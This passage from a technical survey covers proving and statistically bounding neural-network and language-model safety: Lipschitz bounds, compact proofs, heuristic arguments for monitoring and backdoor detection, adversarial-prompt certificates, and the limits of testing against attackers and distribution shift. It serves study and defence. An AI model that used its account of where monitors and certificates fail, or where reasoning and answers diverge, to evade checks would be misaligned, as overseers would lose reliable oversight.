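for all inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. If the input moves by a distance d, the list of scores moves by at most Ld, and the gap between any two scores changes by at most √2·Ld. The decision therefore cannot change within the radius

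(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L)

With L = 1 and top scores of 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is about 0.35. The proof takes one run of the network and a division, with no search.

The difficulty is knowing L and keeping it small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the layers' constants multiply, so six layers that can each triple a distance give a bound of 729. The usual remedy is to restrict every layer's weights to orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Training can enforce this with a penalty, a formula that turns any matrix into an orthogonal one, or update steps that keep the matrices orthogonal. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary network's top class led by 10.2 points on a photograph but lost the lead within a distance of about 0.07. On the same photograph, a network with L = 1 was guaranteed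 to keep its top class within a distance of about 0.24.

Limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant to 1 reduces what a ReLU network can express. For example, a network with two neurons can compute the absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). To meet the limit, each layer's weights must be divided by √2, and the network then computes |x|/2. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so a limit of 1 on the network as a whole would allow it, but this network can't compute it under the per-layer limit. Designers avoid this problem by replacing the ReLU with an operation that sorts pairs of numbers, or by adding a layer's input back to its output, since |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x).

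These networks have recently grown much larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with up to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest classified 57.0% of images correctly, and 41.2% both correctly and with a guaranteed radius of 36/255. When they trained for a radius of 1, the figures fell to 41.0% and 22.4%.

On CIFAR-10, a version with 512 million parameters, trained with additional computer-generated images, had a standard accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a radius of 108/255. These radii measure the total change to an image, so they must be converted before they can be compared with the table above. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 2/255 moves the image by √3072 × 2/255, or about 111/255. The radius of 108/255 therefore covers nearly the whole 2/255 box. By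 this comparison, the network comes within about ten points of the best certified accuracy in the table while making less than half as many mistakes on ordinary images. Its size and the extra training images account for some of the advantage.

A limit of this kind also helps at 8/255. SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at that size in Melis and colleagues' comparison, 40.4%. It limits how much its scores can change when each colour value moves by at most a given amount.

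The method mainly proves robustness and does not show whether ACAS Xu turns the right way. It also fits transformers badly, because the products in attention can behave like x², whose slope grows without limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the traditional design for images. Some implementations also estimate L by approaching the true value from below, so if the program stops too early, L is too small and the radius is too large.

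### Replacing the network with a tree or a program

Engineers can also train a simpler model to imitate the network and deploy that model instead. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation, such as which way to move the paddle in the video game Pong. In 2018, Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a method that turns a trained network's policy into a decision tree, a sequence of questions such as "is the ball more than 3 units to the left?".

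VIPER lets the current decision tree play the game, records the situations it reaches, and trains a new tree on the actions the network would have chosen in them. Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes lead to situations that the network would never have reached. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would greatly worsen the result. The researchers proved that their tree for a simplified version of Pong never loses, and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Both performed as well as the original networks.

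Each path through a decision tree is a short list of inequalities, so a verifier can treat it as one case. But the proof applies only to the tree. Even if the tree and the network agree in 99% of situations, the proof guarantees nothing about the network in the other 1%, so the engineer has to deploy the tree to benefit from the proof.

Trees also need inputs that are individually meaningful. VIPER's trees received the positions and speeds of objects, and no comparable set of tests on single pixels identifies a pedestrian. Even with meaningful inputs, a tree can be a clumsy representation. For example, if a policy acts when x₁ is greater than x₂, with both between 0 and 1, a network needs only one subtraction, but a tree that tests one variable at a time has to approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase. With 25 steps, the tree is still wrong on 1% of the unit square.

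Programs can avoid the staircase, because a programming language can include subtraction or the standard formulas of control engineering. In 2018, Abhinav Verma and colleagues extracted short programs that steer a simulated racing car. The programs drove more smoothly than the network and coped better with unfamiliar tracks, but had slower lap times. The search works only if someone has chosen a language in which a good program is short.

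### Compact proofs

Even when a network can't be changed, knowing how it works can shorten the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. In the main experiments, each input is a sequence of four integers from 0 to 63. A brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million, and counts the correct answers.

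These transformers have one layer of attention and no separate layers of neurons. The attention mostly goes to the largest number in the sequence, and the model then copies that number to its output. A simplified version shows how this knowledge replaces case-by-case checking. Suppose each number's attention score is at least 2 higher than that of the number below it, and each number adds its attention weight to its own output score. The largest number faces the strongest competition when the other three are all exactly one lower. Its attention weight is then

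e² / (e² + 3) ≈ 0.71

and the competing number gets the remaining 0.29. In every other sequence the largest number wins by more. To establish the two assumptions, a program checks 63 differences between neighbouring attention scores and inspects the copying step once. After that, one calculation covers all 16.8 million sequences.

Real models fit a description of their mechanism only approximately, so the proofs establish a lower bound on accuracy. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of knowledge about the mechanism. Averaged over the models, brute force gave an accuracy of 99.9%. A proof that guaranteed about 98% requires work that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64³, or about 262,000). It checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and shows that the others cannot be worse. Proofs whose work grows more slowly than the cube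 guaranteed about 83% at best, and the shortest guaranteed about 30%. At a given proof length, a more faithful description of the mechanism gave a tighter bound.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the method as a general test for explanations of networks. A verifier takes the weights and an explanation and returns a bound on performance. A wrong explanation can make the bound weak but not false, so nobody has to trust the explanation's source.

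The bounds weaken because the explanation doesn't cover all of the weights. When Gross and colleagues subtracted the part of a weight matrix that they understood, they were left with many small numbers with no visible pattern. In the simplified example, the largest number's score is higher than any other by at least 0.42. Suppose each output score also contains 64 unexplained terms, each between −0.01 and 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the terms mostly cancel and contribute about √64 × 0.01 = 0.08. A short proof doesn't check the signs, so it must allow for the worst case, in which the terms add up to 0.64, more than the 0.42 margin, and the bound becomes useless. Checking the signs would restore the bound, but the explanation was meant to avoid that case-by-case work.

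The problem also gets worse with depth. In this example, the worst case is 8 times the typical one after one matrix, 64 times after two of the same kind, and 512 times after three. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors and consider it a key obstacle.

Later work has extended compact proofs to other small models. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier research on the same task had seemed convincing but gave no useful bound. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) turned to the layers of neurons that the original compact-proofs study had left out. In a network that does clock arithmetic, they found that the neurons together approximate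 an integral, much as a row of thin rectangles approximates the area under a curve, so a proof can bound the whole layer at once. Somani's 2026 circuit checks, described in the previous section, continue this effort, but on a finite set of inputs. Even in the successful cases, the savings in computation are modest and the tasks have known answers.

### Heuristic arguments

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up the worst case for such noise and settling for what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation in California, has worked on this idea since before compact proofs. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set it out in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). For two quantities X and Y, the average of their product is

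E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where Cov(X, Y), the covariance, measures how far they vary together. A heuristic argument takes the covariance to be zero until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two, although nobody has proved that there are infinitely many.

Suppose a network takes a dangerous action only when two particular neurons are both on, and each is on for one input in 1,000. If we assume the neurons are independent, we estimate the chance of the dangerous action at one in a million. We then notice that both neurons respond to fog, which appears in 1% of inputs, and that each is on for a tenth of the foggy ones. If they are otherwise independent, the estimate rises to 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. Unlike a correct proof, which stays correct, this estimate can move up or down with each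 new observation.

Such an estimate guarantees nothing. The one-in-a-million figure was wrong by a factor of a hundred, with no sign that it needed correcting, and a third observation could raise the estimate again. Training makes this worse because it searches through a vast number of possible weights and can produce combinations that would be extremely unlikely if the weights were independent. If a network had been trained or tampered with to misbehave on a rare trigger, the neurons involved would be correlated for a reason that the argument did not account for.

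ARC's researchers accept that the estimate is not a guarantee. They reply that for large networks the realistic alternative is sampling, which also gives no worst-case guarantee and usually misses rare events. An argument based on the weights can at least include a mechanism that never fired in any test. The researchers also propose using heuristic arguments for monitoring. If an argument explains why a network behaves well on its training inputs, a monitor can raise an alarm when the network produces a normal-looking output for a different reason.

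Both uses depend on the relevant explanations existing and being short enough to find. In 2025 ARC stated a version of this assumption precisely enough for mathematicians to try to prove or refute it. Suppose a random circuit scrambles 30 bits reversibly. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. This should happen for about 1,000 inputs, so a circuit where it never happens would be a remarkable coincidence. ARC conjectures that every such circuit has a short argument that accounts for theAbsence of these inputs. More precisely, it conjectures that an efficient checker can accept a short argument for every such circuit while accepting none for at least 99% of random circuits. The conjecture is hard to refute, because a refutation would also show that some true statements of the co-NP type from the section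 on small networks have no short proofs, which is itself an open problem. Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't provide a way to find the arguments.

The method is still at an early stage. In January 2026 ARC published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks. ARC's researchers could explain networks with 10 and 32 parameters that find the position of the second-largest number in a short list. They posed a 432-parameter version, which handles lists of ten numbers, as an open challenge. An ACAS Xu network has about 30 times as many parameters as that version.

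Compact proofs and heuristic arguments both need explanations, and two findings suggest that these may be easier to find than researchers had thought. Both suggest that single neurons in language models mix unrelated concepts less than the standard view held. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

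A list of neurons' main jobs doesn't limit their other effects, which a proof must also bound. If each of 10,000 neurons adds at most 0.01 to a score outside its main job, a worst-case bound must allow for a total of 100, although unrelated contributions would typically add up to about 1. The list is more useful for heuristic arguments, which use the typical total and could start from the main jobs, then add correlations as researchers discover them.

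## Replacing worst-case guarantees with statistical ones

A worst-case guarantee covers every input in a stated set. No verifier can yet give one for the text that a large language model writes, so engineers often settle for a statistical guarantee, a bound on how often failures occur. Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot that should never reveal a customer's address. It could make any of three claims:

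- No prompt in a given set makes the chatbot reveal an address.
- If prompts come from a stated distribution D, the chatbot reveals an address with probability at most p.
- The company is 95% confident that this probability is at most p.

A single counterexample refutes a guarantee about every prompt, but a bound on the probability of failure can still hold. That probability is defined only for a particular distribution of prompts, D, which could be last month's customer questions or a collection of known attacks. The 95% confidence level accounts for chance in which prompts are tested. If many companies tested their chatbots this way, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true failure rate.

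### What a clean test run proves

If the chatbot fails with probability p, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run rules out, at 95% confidence, every p for which this number is below 0.05. The borderline case is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 clean tests the bound is therefore 0.0003, and a bound of one in a billion takes about 3 billion clean tests. Extra confidence is cheap by comparison. Going from 95% to 99.9% replaces the 3 with 6.9, so it takes 2.3 times as many tests, whereas a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many.

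When some tests fail, engineers usually use the Clopper–Pearson method of 1934, which finds the largest failure probability that would still produce so few failures at least 5% of the time. One failure in 10,000 tests raises this upper bound from 0.0003 to 0.00047. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that also gives a lower bound. It splits the 5% between the two bounds, so the upper bound after n tests with no failures is about 3.7/n.

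None of these formulas includes the size of the network. The tests don't require access to the weights or a formal statement of the property, only a way to tell whether a given output is a failure.

They do require the engineer to fix n in advance. Someone who checks the results after every test, and stops when they look good, will get a bound that is too low more than 5% of the time. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this with wider intervals that hold for all n simultaneously. Choosing among candidates causes a similar problem. If an engineer runs the same tests on 1,000 versions of a system and keeps one that passed, the bound has to account for the chance that any of the 1,000 could have passed by luck, and 3/n becomes 9.9/n. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) develops a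 refined form of this correction for models that judge other models' answers. Its bound holds for a class of judges at once, so an engineer can pick one after seeing the results.

### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can also support a guarantee about every input in a region. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a new one, g. To classify an image x, g considers copies of x with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel, and returns the class that f is most likely to give to such a copy. If f gives class A to a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is more than one half, then g returns A for every image within the distance

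R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here, a normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around x, and an attacker who moves x moves the whole cloud. Cohen et al. proved that, for a given p, the attacker gains most when f has a straight boundary perpendicular to the movement. The centre of the cloud then starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the boundary, so the attacker must move x by σΦ⁻¹(p) before half of the cloud lies on the wrong side. For every other f, the attacker must move x at least as far. The proof doesn't depend on how f works, so f can be any size.

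The engineer can't compute p exactly and has to estimate it from samples. If all n noisy copies get class A, the calculation from the previous section shows that p is at least α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α. For 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, this lower bound is 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9. This ceiling applies even if f gives class A to every image. Raising the ceiling to 2 takes about 220,000 copies, and raising it to 2.5 takes about 24 million.

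On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified that 49% of test images were classified correctly within a radius of 0.5, 37% within a radius of 1 and 12% within a radius of 3. Larger radii need more noise, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% to 57% and then 44%. Each smoothing certificate took 110 seconds of computation. At radius 1, LipNeXt certified only 22.4% of images in 2026, but its guarantee involves no sampling.

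The engineer generates the noise, so its distribution is known exactly and no attacker can change it. The guarantee therefore covers images that an attacker chooses, unlike most statistical guarantees. But it applies to g, not f, so the engineer has to deploy g and run f many times for each prediction. The deployed program can only estimate which class g would return, and it abstains when the top two classes are too close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 noisy copies per image, and on 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can make it abstain much more often by looking for images near the edge of the certified radius. The region is also still a ball of pixel changes, so it does not contain the photograph in which the pedestrian has stepped to the left.

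### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s onwards, returns a set of possible answers and bounds how often the set misses the right one. Suppose a network names objects in road photographs, and an engineer has 99 labelled photographs that were not used in training. For each one, the engineer calculates a score, 1 minus the probability the network gave the correct label, then sorts the scores. If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the program returns, for each new photograph, every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.2.

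If a new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being in the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the correct label. This argument assumes nothing about the network, and it needs only labels, whereas a verifier would need a formula for "pedestrian".

However, the 90% is an average over cases. If one photograph in ten shows a night scene, the sets could contain the right label 95% of the time by day and 45% of the time at night, because 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9. Engineers can calibrate day and night separately, but only if they have thought of the distinction and collected enough examples of both. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and with only 99 photographs the true figure for one set could easily be 87% or 93%. If the car moves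 to a city whose streets look different from those in the calibration photographs, the argument about the ranking no longer applies.

Coverage does not make a prediction set useful either. A poor network can achieve 90% coverage by including half of all labels in every set, and a braking system still has to decide how to respond to a set that contains both "pedestrian" and "shadow".

### Computing the probability exactly

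When a formula describes the input distribution, an engineer can in principle calculate the failure probability without any sampling. The small network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) violates the property y ≤ 1.5 at the input (1, 0). Suppose its inputs are spread evenly over the square where x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1. Then y exceeds 1.5 in a region of area 0.4375 where both neurons are on, and in two regions of area 0.0625 each where only one is on. These regions cover 0.5625 of the square's total area of 4, so the network fails with probability of about 14.1%.

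A verifier can also bound the failure probability before it finds every region. The linear upper bound y ≤ x₁ + 2 proves the property wherever x₁ is at most −0.5, which is a quarter of the square. With both lower slopes set to 1, the lower bound y ≥ 2x₁ proves that the network fails wherever x₁ is above 0.75, which is an eighth of it. The failure probability is therefore between 12.5% and 75% without any splitting, and each split narrows the range. These bounds are certain, so they need no confidence level.

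Refuting the property took a single input, but the exact probability requires the area of every failing region. This makes it a counting problem. Wurm's translation of 3-SAT shows how much harder counting can be. For a puzzle with n variables and m clauses, the network outputs the number of satisfied clauses. If each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the output reaches m with probability

(number of solutions) / 2ⁿ

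so anyone who can compute the probability can count the solutions. Problems of this kind form the class #P, pronounced "sharp P". When every clause has only two variables, a computer can find a solution quickly, but counting the solutions is still #P-complete, just as it is with three. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a fast exact counter would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including Wurm's question about backdoors. With continuous inputs, even the volume of a single linear region is #P-hard to compute when there are many dimensions.

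Approximate counts are easier to compute. A program can add random conditions to the puzzle, each satisfied by about half of all assignments, and use a SAT solver to check whether any solutions remain. If some solutions usually remain after 20 conditions but none after 21, the puzzle has roughly a million solutions. In 2019, Teodora Baluta and colleagues applied this method to networks whose weights and signals take only two values.

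A language model computes the probability of every possible next token, so a program can calculate the probability of a complete text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But there are far too many possible texts for a program to add up all of their probabilities.

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) explore the most probable texts first. Their program separately totals the probabilities of finished answers that pass a check, finished answers that fail it, and unfinished texts. If the totals are 0.70, 0.12 and 0.18, the model fails with a probability between 0.12 and 0.30. They prove that always extending the most probable unfinished text resolves every text above a given probability in the fewest runs of the model.

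The tests used open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and answers of at most 32 tokens. A prompt counted as safe if the model failed on it at most 10% of the time. On 300 prompts meant to provoke toxic text from Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models, the program certified 142 as safe and 54 as risky. On average, 22% of the probability remained unresolved. The program cannot yet come close to certifying a bound of 0.0003, and longer answers make the search harder.

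Nazeri and colleagues search the same tree for harmful answers only. They add up the probabilities of the answers they find, which gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer. In one experiment they asked a model with 3 billion parameters about making explosives and generated 1,000 tokens in total. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answer and gave an upper bound of about 5%. The search gave a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the true probability could lie anywhere across five orders of magnitude. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that such a bound can show that a model is unsafe but can't show that it is safe.

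### Certificates for language models

Most certificates for language models combine a distribution of prompts with the Clopper–Pearson method. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such distributions. To test conversations, for example, an engineer builds a graph of questions, with edges between related ones. The program follows random paths through the graph, asks the model the questions in that order, and counts the conversations that contain a harmful answer. Each path is an independent draw, so the Clopper–Pearson confidence interval is valid.

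The table lists some results, which hold with high confidence, usually 95%. In the BEAVER rows, a prompt is "risky" if the model's answer has more than a 10% chance of failing the check.

| Prompts | Model | Bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes with a right turn in the rain | Qwen-VL | unsafe answer with probability at least 90% | Chaudhary and colleagues |
| Adversarial requests for private e-mail addresses | Qwen3-4B | reveals information with probability at least 24% | Chaudhary and colleagues |
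| Adversarial requests for leaked e-mail addresses | each of five open models | at least 42% of prompts risky | Wadhwa and colleagues |
| Code completion with adversarial instructions | Llama-3.3-70B | at least 46% of prompts risky | Wadhwa and colleagues |
| Toxic text with adversarial instructions | Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B | at least 83% of prompts risky | Wadhwa and colleagues |
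| Toxic text with adversarial instructions | Qwen3-4B | at least 14% of prompts risky | Wadhwa and colleagues |

Every bound in the table is a lower bound on the failure rate. The certificates prove that these models misbehave under hostile prompts, which takes few samples because the failures are common. Proving that a model behaves well takes many more samples. The BEAVER experiments drew 300 prompts per task, and even if none of them had produced a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 1%.

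BEAVER can also check whether a reasoning model's answer follows from the reasoning it writes first. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases where two such models drafted secure code in their reasoning. The final answer was still risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, so someone reading only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

Errors by the judge also weaken a certificate. If a judge recognises only half of all harmful answers, then 10,000 answers with no alarm give an upper bound of 0.0006 on the rate of harm, instead of 0.0003. That detection rate is also an estimate, based on human-labelled examples. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presents a statistical framework for certifying models with imperfect judges. The researchers stress that the result is relative to those labels, including any bias in them, and they advise against relying on such certificates alone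 when the stakes are high.

### Outputs too rare to sample

A model that looks safe in a single test may still fail regularly once millions of people use it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When the team sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, the model complied at least once with 74.0% of the requests. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

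Importance sampling can estimate such probabilities with far fewer samples. The engineer samples from an altered version of the model, q, that fails much more often than the original, p, and weights each failure y by p(y)/q(y) to correct for sampling from q instead of p. Suppose the original fails once in a million answers and the altered version once in ten. A failing answer is about 100,000 times more likely under q, so its weight is about 0.00001. In 1,000 samples the engineer sees about 100 failures, and the estimate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million.

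Angell and colleagues make the altered version by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, which pushes the model towards compliance. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) change the model's weights instead, which lets them estimate the probabilities of rarer events. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events in their most easily verified setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

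These estimates can be badly wrong without warning. Suppose the model in the example can also fail in a second way, with a probability of nine in a million, and the altered version fails this way ten times less often than the original. A run of 1,000 samples will almost certainly miss the second kind of failure, so the engineer will estimate a failure rate of one in a million when the true rate is one in 100,000. In about one run in 1,100, the second kind does appear, with a weight of 10, and the estimate jumps to 1%. The estimates average out to the true rate over many runs, but the estimate from nearly every single run is too low by a factor of ten.

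Engineers who can see only a model's answers can estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies this method to excessively long answers. For instance, a program might find the longest 10% of answers, generate new prompts similar to those that produced them, find the longest 10% of the new answers, and repeat. After six stages, it has reached answers with a probability of about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The method worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some estimates took only 200 evaluations. However, the prompts came from an artificial distribution over strings of tokens, and the probabilities changed considerably when the researchers changed that distribution. They describe the results as reference measures for comparing models, not as failure rates in real use.

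All these methods require finding at least one failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) also tests a method that does not, inspired by ARC's heuristic arguments. It splits a small model's final activations into two parts, assumes that the parts are independent, and combines every observed first part with every observed second part, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method beat ordinary sampling on events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, but importance sampling did better. The researchers remain interested in the method because it might work where nobody can find a failing input.

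### When the bound no longer applies

Suppose a chatbot fails on every prompt in a certain language and on no others, and one test prompt in 10,000 is in that language. The failure rate is 0.0001, and a run of 10,000 random tests will find no failures 37% of the time. If the company then launches the chatbot in a country where everyone uses that language, it will fail every time. If no prompt becomes more than k times as common as it was in testing, the failure rate grows by a factor of at most k, but nobody knows k in advance. The certificates in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* assume that k is 1. They hold only while the model's weights, decoding procedure, system prompt and distribution of prompts stay the same, and must be recomputed if any of these change.

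An attacker chooses prompts rather than drawing them from D. The 32-bit absolute-value function fails on one input in 4.3 billion, which would satisfy almost any statistical requirement, but an attacker who knows that input can send it every time. Wu and Hilton give jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, as the equivalent for language models. Even an attacker with no special knowledge can keep trying. If a model fails with probability 0.0003, the upper bound after 10,000 tests without a failure, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts will succeed.

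The tests also have to be independent. An engineer might write 100 questions and have a model reword each of them 100 times to get 10,000 tests. If all the versions of a question succeed or fail together, these count as only 100 independent tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. The correct bound is probably somewhere in between, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Rerunning the old tests after repairing the failures they exposed doesn't give a valid bound either, because the engineer has now fitted the system to those tests.

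### Adding up many steps

Most systems do more than one thing that can go wrong. If an agent takes 1,000 steps, and each fails with probability at most 0.0001, then

P(at least one step fails) ≤ 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1

*TRACE* (2026) uses this inequality, the union bound, to show how small risks accumulate over a conversation. The bound holds however the failures are related. If they are independent, the true probability of failure is 0.095, close to the bound of 0.1. If all the steps fail together or not at all, the true probability is 0.0001, but an engineer who doesn't know this can't claim a risk below 0.1.

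To bring the risk of the whole run down to one in a million, each step would need a bound of one in a billion, which takes about 3 billion tests without a failure. Testing complete runs requires just as many steps. If 10,000 runs produce no failures, they bound the failure rate per run at 0.0003, but they contain 10 million steps, the same number that separate tests would need for the equivalent bound of 3 × 10⁻⁷ per step. Complete runs do test each step in situations that the agent actually reaches, which matters because a model can pass every test on single answers and still fail late in a conversation, after a history that no test contained.

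Worst-case safety bounds for single turns shrink quickly when multiplied across a conversation. If a chatbot stays safe with probability at least 0.95 in every turn, whatever came before, the guarantee for 20 turns is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) divides conversations into groups of similar situations and separately bounds the risk of staying within a group and of moving to another. In one example, this roughly doubles the guaranteed probability. For controllers, stochastic certificates can sometimes bound the risk of a whole run at once.

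Combining a statistical bound with a logical proof is harder. Suppose engineers have proved that a car's software stops the car in time if the detector reports every pedestrian. The proof relies on that premise being true, and ordinary logic has no rule for a premise that is true 99.99% of the time. Treating such premises as simply true can lead to false conclusions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, and an engineer is 99.99% sure of each step that it will not fail. A proof assistant that accepted all 1,000 statements as facts would correctly derive that no step fails, although the probability that at least one does could be as high as 10%.

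Engineers usually keep probability out of the proof itself. They prove that the system is safe if no component fails, then use the union bound to limit the probability of failure by adding up the components' failure rates. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* proposes using such rates for sensors and mechanical parts as inputs to a safety model, and mentions the propagation of uncertainty as a difficulty. The rates must all refer to the same conditions and unit of time. An engineer can't add a failure rate per photograph to a failure rate per hour without knowing how many photographs the system processes per hour and how their errors are related. The chances that the estimated bounds are wrong also add up. If 1,000 bounds each hold with 95% confidence, up to 50 may be wrong on average. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao complains that there is no formal way to combine the results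 of robustness tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

### The case for probabilistic safety

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that for robots and self-driving cars, researchers should stop aiming for worst-case proofs. For a system S in an environment E, they would replace the goal

S, E ⊨ every scenario is safe

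with

S, E ⊨ P(scenario is unsafe) < θ

where θ is a limit that society accepts. Their main argument is that nobody has managed to prove a self-driving car safe in every situation, despite decades of work, and that a proof may become feasible once it can leave out some extremely rare cases. Engineers could then lower θ step by step as they find and repair failures. Society already works with such limits. He and colleagues cite 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, also describes probabilistic verification as the more natural approach for systems with so much uncertainty, while noting the weaker guarantee.

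The argument is convincing for the robot, since 30,000 items without a failure would be enough. For the aircraft limit, the same calculation gives 3 billion flight hours, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft, and any change to the software would restart the count. Aviation engineers reach 10⁻⁹ by multiplying the failure rates of independent parts rather than by testing whole aircraft. For example, two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours fail in the same hour with probability 10⁻¹⁰. Two copies of a neural network are not independent because they fail on the same inputs, and separately trained networks may share failures if they learned from similar data.

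A different objection concerns attackers, and He and colleagues partly accept it. They divide the environment into parts that don't react to the system, such as the weather, and parts that do, such as people who try to defeat its safety measures. For the parts that react, they assume the worst behaviour that laws and expert knowledge allow. The engineer therefore still needs a worst-case argument for the part of the problem where one is hardest to get.

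Critics also doubt that a probability is good enough for the gravest risks. A 1% chance that a robot drops a parcel is tolerable, but a 1% chance that an AI system permanently escapes human control is not, and there are no independent trials from which to estimate that chance. Settling for a probability might not save much work either, because most of the effort may go into describing the system and the world precisely enough to calculate one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) accepts quantitative guarantees and asks for high assurance, but its guarantees hold relative to a world model. He and colleagues face the same difficulty with simulators. A billion simulated journeys can make the confidence interval very narrow, but the estimate will still be wrong if pedestrians in the simulator never step out from behind a parked van.

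## Modelling the environment the system acts in

A proof of Property 3 of ACAS Xu covers a single advisory, but the system issues a new one every second, and whether the aircraft collide depends on the advisories over the next minute or two. Property 3 requires only that the network advise some turn when the intruder is straight ahead. A network that alternated between left and right turns every second would satisfy the property every time, yet the aircraft would continue almost straight ahead into the intruder.

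To prove anything about collisions, an engineer has to add a model of how the aircraft moves. Write x_t for the state of the encounter at time t, π for the network's choice of action, and f for the equations of motion. The system then follows

x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t))

and it is safe if x_t never enters a set of unsafe states, whichever permitted state it starts from. Researchers call a property of one run of the network open-loop and a property of the repeated cycle closed-loop.

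### Feeding the output back in

The usual method computes the set of states the system can reach in one step, treats that set as the new input, and repeats. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, and once a second a network moves it sideways by

u = 0.5·ReLU(−x) − 0.5·ReLU(x)

This equals −0.5x, so the car halves its offset every second. Its offset starts between −1 and 1, and the property to verify is that the car never gets 2 metres from the centre.

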